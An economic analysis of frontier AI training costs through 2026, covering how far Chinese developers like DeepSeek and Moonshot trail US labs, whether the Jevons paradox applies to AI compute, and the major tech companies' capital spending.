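The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, Gordon (2026) wrote that the model cast doubt on the idea that American companies could keep their lead simply by outspending Chinese ones. According to Gordon, Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months.

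Everyone in this dispute accepts that training a model to a given capability gets cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and language models have followed a similar course. The two sides disagree first about how soon followers catch up with the leading developers.

### How far behind are the followers?

Amodei judged V3's performance close to that of American models 7 to 10 months older. He also thought competition in reasoning models such as R1 was at a temporary "crossover point", because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. A developer could make large gains by spending $1 million instead of $100,000, and several companies could afford that. He expected this to change rapidly once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

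The followers did not fall further behind, though he had expected them to. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated in its technical report that the model was about 3 to 6 months behind the best American ones on standard reasoning tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, estimated the gap at about 8 months, based on nine tests in five subjects (CAISI, 2026). That is close to what Amodei had estimated for V3 sixteen months earlier.

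CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. V4 looked only about 2 months behind on the results DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of the tests were not public, so developers could not easily train for them. CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it also reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

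The size of the gap depends heavily on the task:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| Computer security challenges | 32% | 71% |

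GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. A customer would have noticed no difference when getting help with mathematics homework, but a large one when looking for security flaws.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further, but unevenly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a program that users see. It also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 appeared the month before, in the same evaluator's text ranking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tests. Eight months is still a reasonable estimate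 of the gap for demanding work, but it is too long for much everyday work.

Better methods alone would not have brought followers this close to the leaders. Epoch AI describes Chinese and open-weight developers as having roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, and better methods would take 12 to 20 months to make up that gap at the rates above. Epoch AI also tentatively thinks that training on leading models' answers reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold. If the reduction is a factor of three, the remaining gap would take about 6 to 10 months to close. This calculation is crude, but it fits the observed lag and suggests that followers are close partly because of the leaders' own spending.

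### What a lead has to earn

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a final training run and can charge a premium only until a follower matches the model. To recover that cost, it must earn $125 million a month over an 8-month lead, or $250 million a month over a 4-month lead, after paying for the chips that serve customers. For a $10 billion run, the size Amodei had expected for 2026, those figures rise to $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion a month.

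The true requirement is harder to meet in one way, because experiments cost more than final runs. At the three companies whose spending is known, final runs made up between 10% and 23% of R&D compute. At those shares, a $1 billion run would be part of $4.4 billion to $10.4 billion of R&D compute, or $550 million to $1.3 billion a month over an 8-month lead, although some of that research also benefits later models.

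Recovering the cost is also easier because a model keeps earning money after a rival catches up. If it earns a quarter as much per month for a year after its lead ends, a $1 billion run breaks even by earning $91 million a month during an 8-month lead, or $143 million a month during a 4-month one. Halving the lead then raises the required monthly earnings by a little over half instead of doubling them.

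Leaders also replace their own models. A company that releases a new model every six months has moved many of its customers to it before a follower 8 months behind matches the old one. Shortening that lag to 7 months would do the company little harm, but a lag of 3 months would hurt, because for half of every cycle customers could get a comparable model elsewhere for much less.

How much less a developer can earn because of a rival model depends on the rival's licence. Taboga notes that the cost of renting chips limits what anyone can charge for an open-weight model. According to Gordon, a million tokens of output in July 2026 cost $50 from Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Fable 5's price can help repay its training cost only to the extent that customers will pay extra for a better model, or for something other than the model itself.

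Some customers had already decided they did not need the best models. Gordon reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to Kimi. In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure overstates the shift, because most Claude users, for instance, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

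Pilz and colleagues call this kind of limit a performance ceiling. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognize 20 commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. Once a cheap model reaches the ceiling for a task, the leading developer loses its advantage. It keeps that advantage where people compete directly, as in lawsuits or financial trading, because a slightly better model may be enough to win the case or the trade. Leaders' income therefore depends on whether new, harder uses appear as fast as older ones hit their ceilings.

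### What protects leaders and what holds followers back

Customers usually buy a service rather than a bare model, and Taboga argues that this protects the large American companies. These companies bundle their AI with office software and search, and switching suppliers takes effort. Businesses also want contracts with a company they trust. Gordon reports that Congress was questioning American companies, including Airbnb, about their use of Chinese models.

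Trust can also work against American suppliers. In June 2026 US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and wrote that the best AI should not belong to a few people or be open to withdrawal at any moment. Open weights also weaken the protection that trust gives American suppliers, because customers can use a Chinese model without relying on a Chinese supplier. Airbnb, for example, said it ran the few Chinese models it used through approved American providers.

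Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it did not have enough chips, and the model produced 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Fable 5. This lack of serving capacity limited Moonshot's own sales, but any cloud company with spare chips could offer the model once its parameters were public.

These advantages also protect companies more reliably than training budgets. Microsoft could keep its office customers while serving them a free model that someone else trained. Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. If the profits go to companies that distribute AI, those companies will pay for frontier runs only when a better model brings them more business than a free model that is 8 months behind.

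Followers would struggle to make progress without the leaders. According to Epoch AI, even a follower that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and usually longer to work out which parts of the method mattered. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Followers also have to run their own experiments, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

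Leaders have some control over how much followers learn. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, so leaders can currently learn more from its publications than it can from theirs. A leader can also keep its best model private, or sell it only to chosen customers, to prevent others from training on its answers. This lengthens the leader's lead but reduces the income it earns from the model, because fewer people can use it.

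### Will investors stop paying?

Investors in private companies did not draw that conclusion in January 2025. In the week Nvidia's share price fell, the Japanese investment company SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of almost $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation a few months earlier. Lovely thought that valuation was incompatible with AI becoming a commodity, since nobody pays dozens of times revenue for a commodity producer.

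By July 2026 investors were paying far more than that for a follower. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 lists Z.ai's market value as $65 billion on 17 July and its 2025 revenue as $105 million, a ratio of about 600. Kimi K3, a competitor's model released the day before, had overtaken Z.ai's best open-weight model.

Such prices make sense only to people who expect something much larger later. Amodei's essay describes one possibility, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which could help build its successors and so turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. An investor who believes this may fund several runs that each lose money. Google and Meta can also pay for runs with money from their other businesses. Neither source is unlimited, and investors' willingness so far is weak evidence of what they would do after several years of losses.

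For more efficient training to prove the forecasts wrong, one of two things would have to happen. Better models could stop being worth much more to customers because existing models already did most paid work about as well as it can be done. Or competitors could come within three or four months of the leaders on the difficult work that still commands a premium, while the leaders' earnings grew more slowly than the cost of their runs. If that cost grows 2.4 times a year and the lead stays at 8 months, monthly earnings from the newest models must also grow about 2.4 times a year to keep pace. If the lead halves over the same year and the models earn nothing after it ends, monthly earnings must grow 4.8 times. Either change would stop the rise in spending only if companies with other income and investors hoping for a lasting lead also stopped funding costlier runs.

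## Does greater efficiency raise spending, as the Jevons paradox suggests?

Greater efficiency can raise spending on AI only if customers or developers respond strongly enough. When people began citing the Jevons paradox in January 2025, they had little evidence of how strong that response would be. The paradox comes from an argument about Victorian coal, and even Jevons did not apply it to every use of coal.

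### What Jevons argued

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons considered what would happen as Britain's coal became scarce and expensive. Many people expected better engines and furnaces to solve the problem. Even a good steam engine got at most about a sixth of the possible work out of its coal, and an open fire at home lost at least four-fifths of its heat.

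Jevons thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of coal to reduce consumption, and he explained why with the example of iron-making blast furnaces. The iron trade's coal consumption is the number of furnaces times the coal each one burns. If each furnace needs less coal for the same output, making iron becomes more profitable, so investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the new furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. If this did not happen within one industry, Jevons expected that industry's progress to stimulate others that burned coal.

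Jevons's most striking figures came from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold. These figures imply that iron output grew about thirtyfold or more. Fuel savings can hardly explain all of that growth, since Britain was also building railways at the time. A book that Jevons quoted attributed the growth of the iron trade to the fuel-saving process only "in some part".

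Efficiency can also create new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so engines of this kind burned almost no coal in total. Later engineers raised the work obtained from a bushel of coal about fourteenfold in less than a century, and mine owners could then pump out flooded pits at a profit. Jevons thought a more economical engine would also make the steam plough common, which in 1865 cost about as much to run as a team of horses.

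Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of the country's coal. He thought coal saved there would mostly remain for later generations. Other economists doubted his wider argument. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called it "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

Economists now call the extra use of a resource that follows when people use it more efficiently the rebound effect. Suppose furnaces need half as much coal per ton of iron. If iron output grows by 50%, coal consumption falls by a quarter instead of a half, which is a partial rebound. If output triples, coal consumption rises by 50%. Only the second outcome is the Jevons paradox, also called backfire.

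### How the paradox reached AI

On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Fortune reported that Bank of America analysts used the same term the next day when forecasting that businesses would adopt more AI as it became smarter and cheaper. Within about a week, the public radio programme Planet Money explained the idea in *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025).

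Nadella had reason to like the argument, as Microsoft was about to report quarterly results and Fortune expected investors to ask whether DeepSeek's success would change the company's spending plans.

He and the analysts also made a weaker claim than the paradox does. They said that people would use more AI, which is true of almost anything that gets cheaper. If the price of a token falls by 90% and people use five times as many tokens, spending halves. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) pointed out that the paradox holds only where demand responds very strongly to price, and called the idea that demand for AI would grow enough "at best, questionable".

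### How strongly must customers respond?

Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, then:

quantity ∝ price^(−ε)

Spending is price times quantity, so:

spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

Here is what happens when the price falls to a quarter:

| Elasticity (ε) | Quantity bought | Spending |
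|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | Halves |
| 1 | 4 times as much | Stays level |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | Doubles |

Total compute follows the same pattern if the price fell because each answer now takes a quarter of the compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use twice as much AI, so total compute falls by half. If usage had not changed, total compute would have fallen to a quarter of its original level, so the rebound in usage cancels a third of the saving.

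This assumes that compute makes up the whole price. If it makes up only half, a 10% cut in the compute needed lowers the price by 5%, so the elasticity must exceed about 2 for total compute to rise. The same applies to Scottish iron, since coal was only one of the ironmakers' costs.

The nearest historical evidence comes from cloud computing, in which businesses rent computers over the internet. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on Bitcoin's electricity consumption, collects several estimates, none of which measures demand for AI. A study of Amazon's early cloud service put the elasticity at 1.2 in 2013. More recent studies found 0.63 to 0.94 for various types of customer and machine, and about 0.5 in another setting. If the price fell to a quarter of its original level, spending would rise by about a third at an elasticity of 1.2, but fall by 8–40% at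 0.63 to 0.94 and by half at 0.5. The lower figures might mean that demand became less responsive as the market matured, although the studies measured different things.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made an early estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI. They used data from the marketplace OpenRouter, where several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. When one seller's price changed relative to the others', the elasticity was just above one, which would weakly support the Jevons paradox if it held for the whole market. The market-wide elasticity is probably lower, because some of the extra customers had presumably switched from another seller of the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the paradox had limited scope in the short run. Two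 of the four work for Microsoft, so they had no obvious motive to contradict Nadella.

The same problem affects any estimate based on one seller's prices. When OpenAI discounted two of its models in the summer of 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, but most of the market share they gained came from rival developers, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through the same marketplace, found that demand was inelastic overall (an elasticity below one), with some evidence of the paradox among very cheap models.

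Demirer and colleagues called their estimate preliminary, and it depends on day-to-day price changes. Companies need more time than that to design new products in response to cheaper tokens, just as Jevons's furnaces took years to build. The response could therefore be much larger later, even if the short-run elasticity is low.

### A laboratory choosing the size of a training run

The elasticity formula describes customers buying AI. A developer planning a training run must instead decide how much improvement to pay for in its next model. The following illustration separates the cases.

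Suppose a laboratory spends S dollars on a run, and that each dollar buys A units of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the quality of the methods. The product A·S determines how good the model is, and v(A·S) is what the model is worth to the laboratory. It chooses S to maximise:

v(A·S) − S

The best choice is to spend until the last dollar adds one dollar of value. If value grows as k(A·S)^0.5, where A is efficiency, S is spending and k is a constant, the last dollar adds k√A ÷ (2√S). This equals 1 when S = k²A/4, so doubling efficiency doubles spending. If value is k·log(A·S), using the natural logarithm, the last dollar adds k/S, so the best S is k regardless of efficiency.

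The table shows how this applies to a laboratory that starts by spending $100 million. In one case, value approaches a ceiling, V, and c is another constant.

| How value depends on effective compute | Best spending | After efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Square root: k(A·S)^0.5 | k²A/4 | $200 million |
| Logarithm: k·log(A·S) | k | $100 million |
| Ceiling: V − c/(A·S) | √(c/A) | $71 million |
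| Fixed target T: nothing more is worth having | T/A | $50 million |

Greater efficiency has two opposing effects on spending. Each dollar buys more improvement, which is a reason to spend more, but the laboratory already has a better model for its existing budget, so further improvement may be worth less. The first effect is larger with the square root, and the two cancel exactly with the logarithm.

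Jeffrey Emanuel's naive calculation, which divided the demand for compute by 25 or 30, assumed a fixed target. Amodei rejected that assumption, but his essay supports two different predictions. In one passage, he says that better methods usually lead companies "to spend more, not less", which matches the square root. In another, he says that companies put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost" they had already planned, which matches the logarithm.

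In Amodei's coding example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks solved, which fits a logarithmic curve. If every extra task is worth the same, more efficient methods don't change the best level of spending. That level rises only if later tasks are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei did think the value increased steeply, and he compared a tenfold increase in spending with the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

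Amodei's main argument, though, would hold even if efficiency left spending unchanged. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods and still carry out the multi-billion-dollar runs they were planning, which would produce better models. Forecasts of costlier runs can therefore be right without the Jevons paradox, as long as developers don't use the savings to cut spending and something else, such as a growing market, keeps raising budgets.

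### What past spending can show

Before V3, the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year while each dollar of training became about four times as productive each year, which fits Amodei's claim. If efficiency alone caused the rise in spending, a tenfold increase in effective compute must have made a model about 2.5 times as valuable.

But the logarithm fits the record just as well if k grew 2.4-fold a year, perhaps because AI attracted more customers or investors grew more optimistic. Efficiency would then have contributed nothing to the rise in spending. Even the fixed target fits if developers raised it more than ninefold a year. The record shows that other forces outweighed any savings from efficiency, but it cannot show whether efficiency itself increased spending.

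Competition is one reason to expect developers to keep aiming for better models as training becomes more efficient. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) present a theoretical model in which customers compare each developer's AI model with its rivals'. Each improvement by one company reduces the value of what the others have already built, so even the leader must keep investing to hold its position. They call this the Red Queen effect. If every developer adopted DeepSeek's methods, a company that cut its budget in response would save money but fall behind any rival that kept spending.

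Budgets still limit spending. If efficiency improves fourfold a year and value grows with the square root of effective compute, a $100 million run becomes a $100 billion run in five years. In the illustration, a laboratory that can raise only $120 million will spend all of it after efficiency doubles, even though it would prefer a $200 million run, and the next doubling will not change its spending.

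SemiAnalysis broadly agreed with Amodei that laboratories had been spending more in absolute terms to get more capable models. It called the Jevons paradox "overhyped" but "closer to reality" than the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency had left the industry with far too many chips. As evidence, it said DeepSeek's models had already created enough demand to affect H100 and H200 prices.

That was only four days after Nvidia's shares fell, and the higher prices may have reflected a brief rush to run R1. By March 2025, chips of that generation were in a buyers' market. A few days of higher prices are weak evidence about the Jevons paradox, which took decades to play out in the coal trade.

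### Barnett's case for rising spending

Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI written in the weeks after R1's release, agreed with Nadella's conclusion but rejected the analogy with coal. He wrote that economists widely dispute whether the Jevons paradox applies to modern energy markets, and that most studies find only a partial rebound, so total energy use still falls. The effect also varies by resource. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while more fuel-efficient cars have mostly saved fuel, and no economic law determines which pattern AI will follow.

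Barnett thought the answer depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses and consumers replace other things with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. In the simplest standard model, with σ for this elasticity:

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

Suppose AI takes 1% of all spending and its price falls to a quarter. If σ is 1.5, AI's share rises to about 2%, and economists would call it a gross substitute for other goods. If σ is 0.5, its share falls to about 0.5%, and it is a gross complement. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, σ is almost equal to the ordinary price elasticity, so Barnett's test and the earlier formula nearly always agree.

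The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, after inflation. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. When prices fall that far, spending can rise greatly even if the price elasticity of demand is only slightly above one. At an elasticity of 1.25, a trillionfold fall in price would raise spending a thousandfold.

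The trend reversed after the dot-com crash of 2000. Computing kept getting cheaper, but spending on it grew only modestly, and its share of GDP shrank to about 0.6%. Barnett suggested that consumer markets had become saturated. A second mobile phone, for example, adds little to the first, because a person can use only one at a time. He accepted that AI could follow the same path. Once nearly everyone has a good language model for routine tasks, a method that halves the compute the model needs would mainly reduce how much compute people use.

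Barnett expected that this limit would not apply to AI, because AI might replace human labour. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, 100 times the share spent on computing hardware. If AI could do everything that workers do, he argued, businesses would have good reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on people. Better methods would help bring that about sooner, partly through the performance effect. He thought V3's main innovations would improve even the largest models, and so make large training runs more attractive.

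The hundredfold figure is uncertain because competition can push the price of AI below the wages it replaces. An employer that pays a worker $60,000 a year would pay up to $60,000 for an AI system that does the same job. But if competing suppliers offer it for $6,000, the employer will pay $6,000, and its spending will return to the old level only if it wants ten times as much work done at the new price. Replacing labour makes the possible market for AI enormous, but total spending depends on how much demand grows as the price falls.

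Barnett also drew too strong a conclusion from the recent past. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly, and he said this directly contradicted the idea that algorithmic progress reduces spending. The rise shows that spending need not fall when methods improve, but it might have been even faster without the better methods, if developers had needed to buy more chips to reach the same results.

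### Can people have enough AI?

Since Barnett's essay, other researchers have argued that demand for AI compute differs from demand for phones because users can always ask a model to do more work on the same task. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a paper on AI's energy use, argues that demand for computing was limited for earlier models because developers trained them on human-written text, which is in limited supply. A reasoning model, by contrast, can turn extra computation into better answers, so demand has no natural saturation point as long as the answers keep improving.

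That condition is not enough, because customers must also find the improvement worth its price. Someone asking for a recipe would gain little from a hundred times as much computation, while a company checking a major contract might pay for it. The supposed limit on earlier models did not hold spending down either, since the cost of the largest training runs was rising quickly while developers still relied mainly on human text.

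Zhang and Zhang describe how demand could become very elastic among businesses that build products on AI models. When tokens are expensive, a business might send each customer's question to a model once. If the price falls, it can build an agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses other software and keeps more information in memory. If the price falls to a quarter and the agent uses ten times as many tokens per question, the business spends 2.5 times as much even if it gains no customers, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7. Zhang and Zhang call this a structural Jevons paradox because businesses change how their products work instead of just selling more of them.

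The mechanism is plausible and resembles Jevons's example of the steam engine, which people put to new uses once it became cheap enough to run. But Zhang and Zhang derived the result from assumptions about how businesses behave, and their simulations use the same assumptions, so the simulations are not independent evidence that businesses behave that way. The size of the effect depends on how many tasks become worth giving to an agent when the price falls. After a business has switched to agents, another price cut has the same effect only if the business finds an even more demanding way to use the tokens.

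## What happened to spending on frontier AI after January 2025?

Spending on AI rose steeply after January 2025. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, and in October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year. The increase contradicts the prediction that cheap training would soon shrink AI budgets, but it does not show that more efficient training caused the growth.

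### The four companies' budgets

Two of the four companies announced their spending plans for 2025 before Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, and the other two announced theirs within two weeks afterwards. On 3 January Microsoft said it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its financial year ending that June. Meta announced $60–65 billion on 24 January, Alphabet about $75 billion on 4 February, and Amazon about $100 billion on 6 February.

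The 2025 totals in the table below come from the companies' own results. The 2026 guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's quarterly tally of company statements.

| Company | Plan in early 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $100 billion | About $130 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
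| Alphabet | About $75 billion | About $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $80 billion (AI data centres, year to June) | About $118 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | About $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

All four companies spent more in 2025 than they had planned, though Microsoft's plan covered a different period and only part of its spending. Together they spent about $410 billion.

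The February 2025 announcements are weak evidence of how V3 affected companies' plans, because companies settle budgets over months and had already ordered many of the chips. The 2026 budgets are better evidence because the companies set them a year later, after their engineers had had plenty of time to study DeepSeek's methods. The companies then raised those budgets during the year. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but it attributed the cut to late deliveries from outside suppliers.

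In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected a higher total.

### What the money buys

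Capital expenditure covers far more than training. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. Much of the money spent in 2026 will therefore pay for computing in the 2030s. Amazon's total also includes spending on its shopping and delivery business. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter.

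Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute for research, training and serving users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

By a rough calculation, final training runs account for only a small part of the demand for AI compute. They took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If the share was similar at the other four developers, and the five together used half of the world's AI compute, their final runs used about 3.5% of the world total. Cutting the compute needed for those runs by 90% would alone have reduced total demand by about 3%. The reduction would be larger if the same methods also cut the compute needed for experiments and everyday use.

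Capital expenditure is therefore good evidence of total spending on AI compute, but poor evidence of how much the most expensive training run cost.

### What do the largest runs cost now?

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much it costs to train a 2026 frontier model. No developer has published a training cost for one, as DeepSeek did for V3, and the detailed public estimates mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier. The available figures for 2026 are growth rates and budgets, and one can only infer the cost of a training run from them.

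Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated page of statistics, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. It does not specify the years or the definition of cost behind that rate, but the rate is consistent with two others on the page. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the computing power a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

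That is faster than the rate of 2.4 times a year behind Epoch AI's forecast of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate between the two, equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the three rates lead to very different costs at the start of 2027, as the first three rows below show.

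| Method | Implied cost |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2.4 times a year | $1.1 billion |
| Growth of 2.8 times a year | $2.1 billion |
| Growth of 3.5 times a year | $4.7 billion |
| Three months' use of a one-gigawatt data centre | $1.8 billion |
| 7% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 | $3.5 billion, for all its final runs together |

The fourth row is based on the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over six years, the up-front cost is $6.3 billion a year, so using the whole site for three months costs about $1.8 billion, including operating costs. The largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt in late 2026. The largest of all, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 30% of its peak for three months,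 it could do about a thousand times as much computation as V3's pre-training required. There is no public evidence that any developer has devoted an entire site of this size to one run for that long.

The last row's $3.5 billion is the amount OpenAI would spend on final training runs in 2026 if they took the same share of its compute spending as in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. The share may have fallen, because OpenAI now serves far more users than in 2024. The $3.5 billion also covers all final runs, so the most expensive single run would cost less.

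These methods suggest the largest runs of 2026 cost between $1 billion and $5 billion, so the first billion-dollar run probably happened when forecast or a little earlier. None of the estimates reaches the $10 billion that Amodei thought possible for 2026. His forecast could still be right under a broader definition of cost, such as one that uses rental prices or includes experiments.

Estimates of training cost can differ widely even for well-documented models. Meta published the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which come to $62 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. Taboga reports that the Stanford AI Index put the cost of training the same model at about $170 million. Errors could easily be larger for models whose developers publish nothing.

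Epoch AI's fivefold growth in training compute is an average over the years since 2020, so it cannot show whether that growth changed after V3. A slowdown that began in 2025 would barely have changed the average yet.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, spent more as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's was growing threefold.

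### Slower growth in chips

One measure of growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, which still doubles it about every nine months.

V3 cannot have started this slowdown, because it came out at the end of 2024. Epoch AI describes a surge in 2023 that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Sixfold annual growth would have been hard to sustain in any case.

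The slower rate matters for forecasts of training costs. If the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. A run that used 1% of the world's AI compute would need 32% five years later. Long before that, developers would have to buy chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers, take compute away from serving customers, or let their runs grow more slowly.

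Budgets can also rise while growth in computing power slows. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power implies that spending on chips rose about 1.7-fold a year.

### DeepSeek's next model

DeepSeek also used more compute. It released V4 in two sizes in April 2026, and its technical report gives enough detail to estimate the pre-training compute of both, using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

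| | V3 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compared with V3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |

V4 Pro used about three times as much compute as V3. Most of the increase came from training on more than twice as much text, since the number of active parameters rose by only a third.

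With V4 Flash alone, the smaller of its new models, DeepSeek could have replaced V3.2 with a somewhat better model using about three-quarters of V3's compute. Before post-training, V4 Flash beat V3.2, an update of V3 with the same number of parameters, on most of DeepSeek's own tests. On MMLU-Pro, for example, it scored 68.3% compared with 65.5%, although it did slightly worse in competition mathematics. DeepSeek also used the efficiency gain to build a stronger model, V4 Pro, which scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro and nearly doubled V3.2's score on a test of factual knowledge, from 28.3% to 55.2%.

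The V4 report gives neither GPU-hours nor a cost, so there is no official figure to compare with V3's $5.6 million. At V3's average speed and $2 per GPU-hour, V4 Pro's pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million. This is only an illustration, because V4 has a different design and DeepSeek may have trained it on different chips.

There are also reasons to think the real cost was higher. Unlike V3's training, which went smoothly, V4's had sudden jumps in prediction error. DeepSeek could go back to an earlier saved version, but the jumps kept returning until its engineers changed how the model chose its experts and capped some extreme values. Post-training was also more elaborate than V3's, which had taken just 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate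 more than ten of them.

Tripling compute in 16 months is growth of about 2.3 times a year. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it rose more than eightfold in those 16 months, so DeepSeek's runs became smaller relative to the leaders' although they grew.

### DeepSeek's fundraising

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raising about $7.4 billion. The round valued the company at more than $50 billion, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The investors reportedly included DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, the internet companies Tencent, NetEase and JD.com, and businesses linked to the battery maker CATL.

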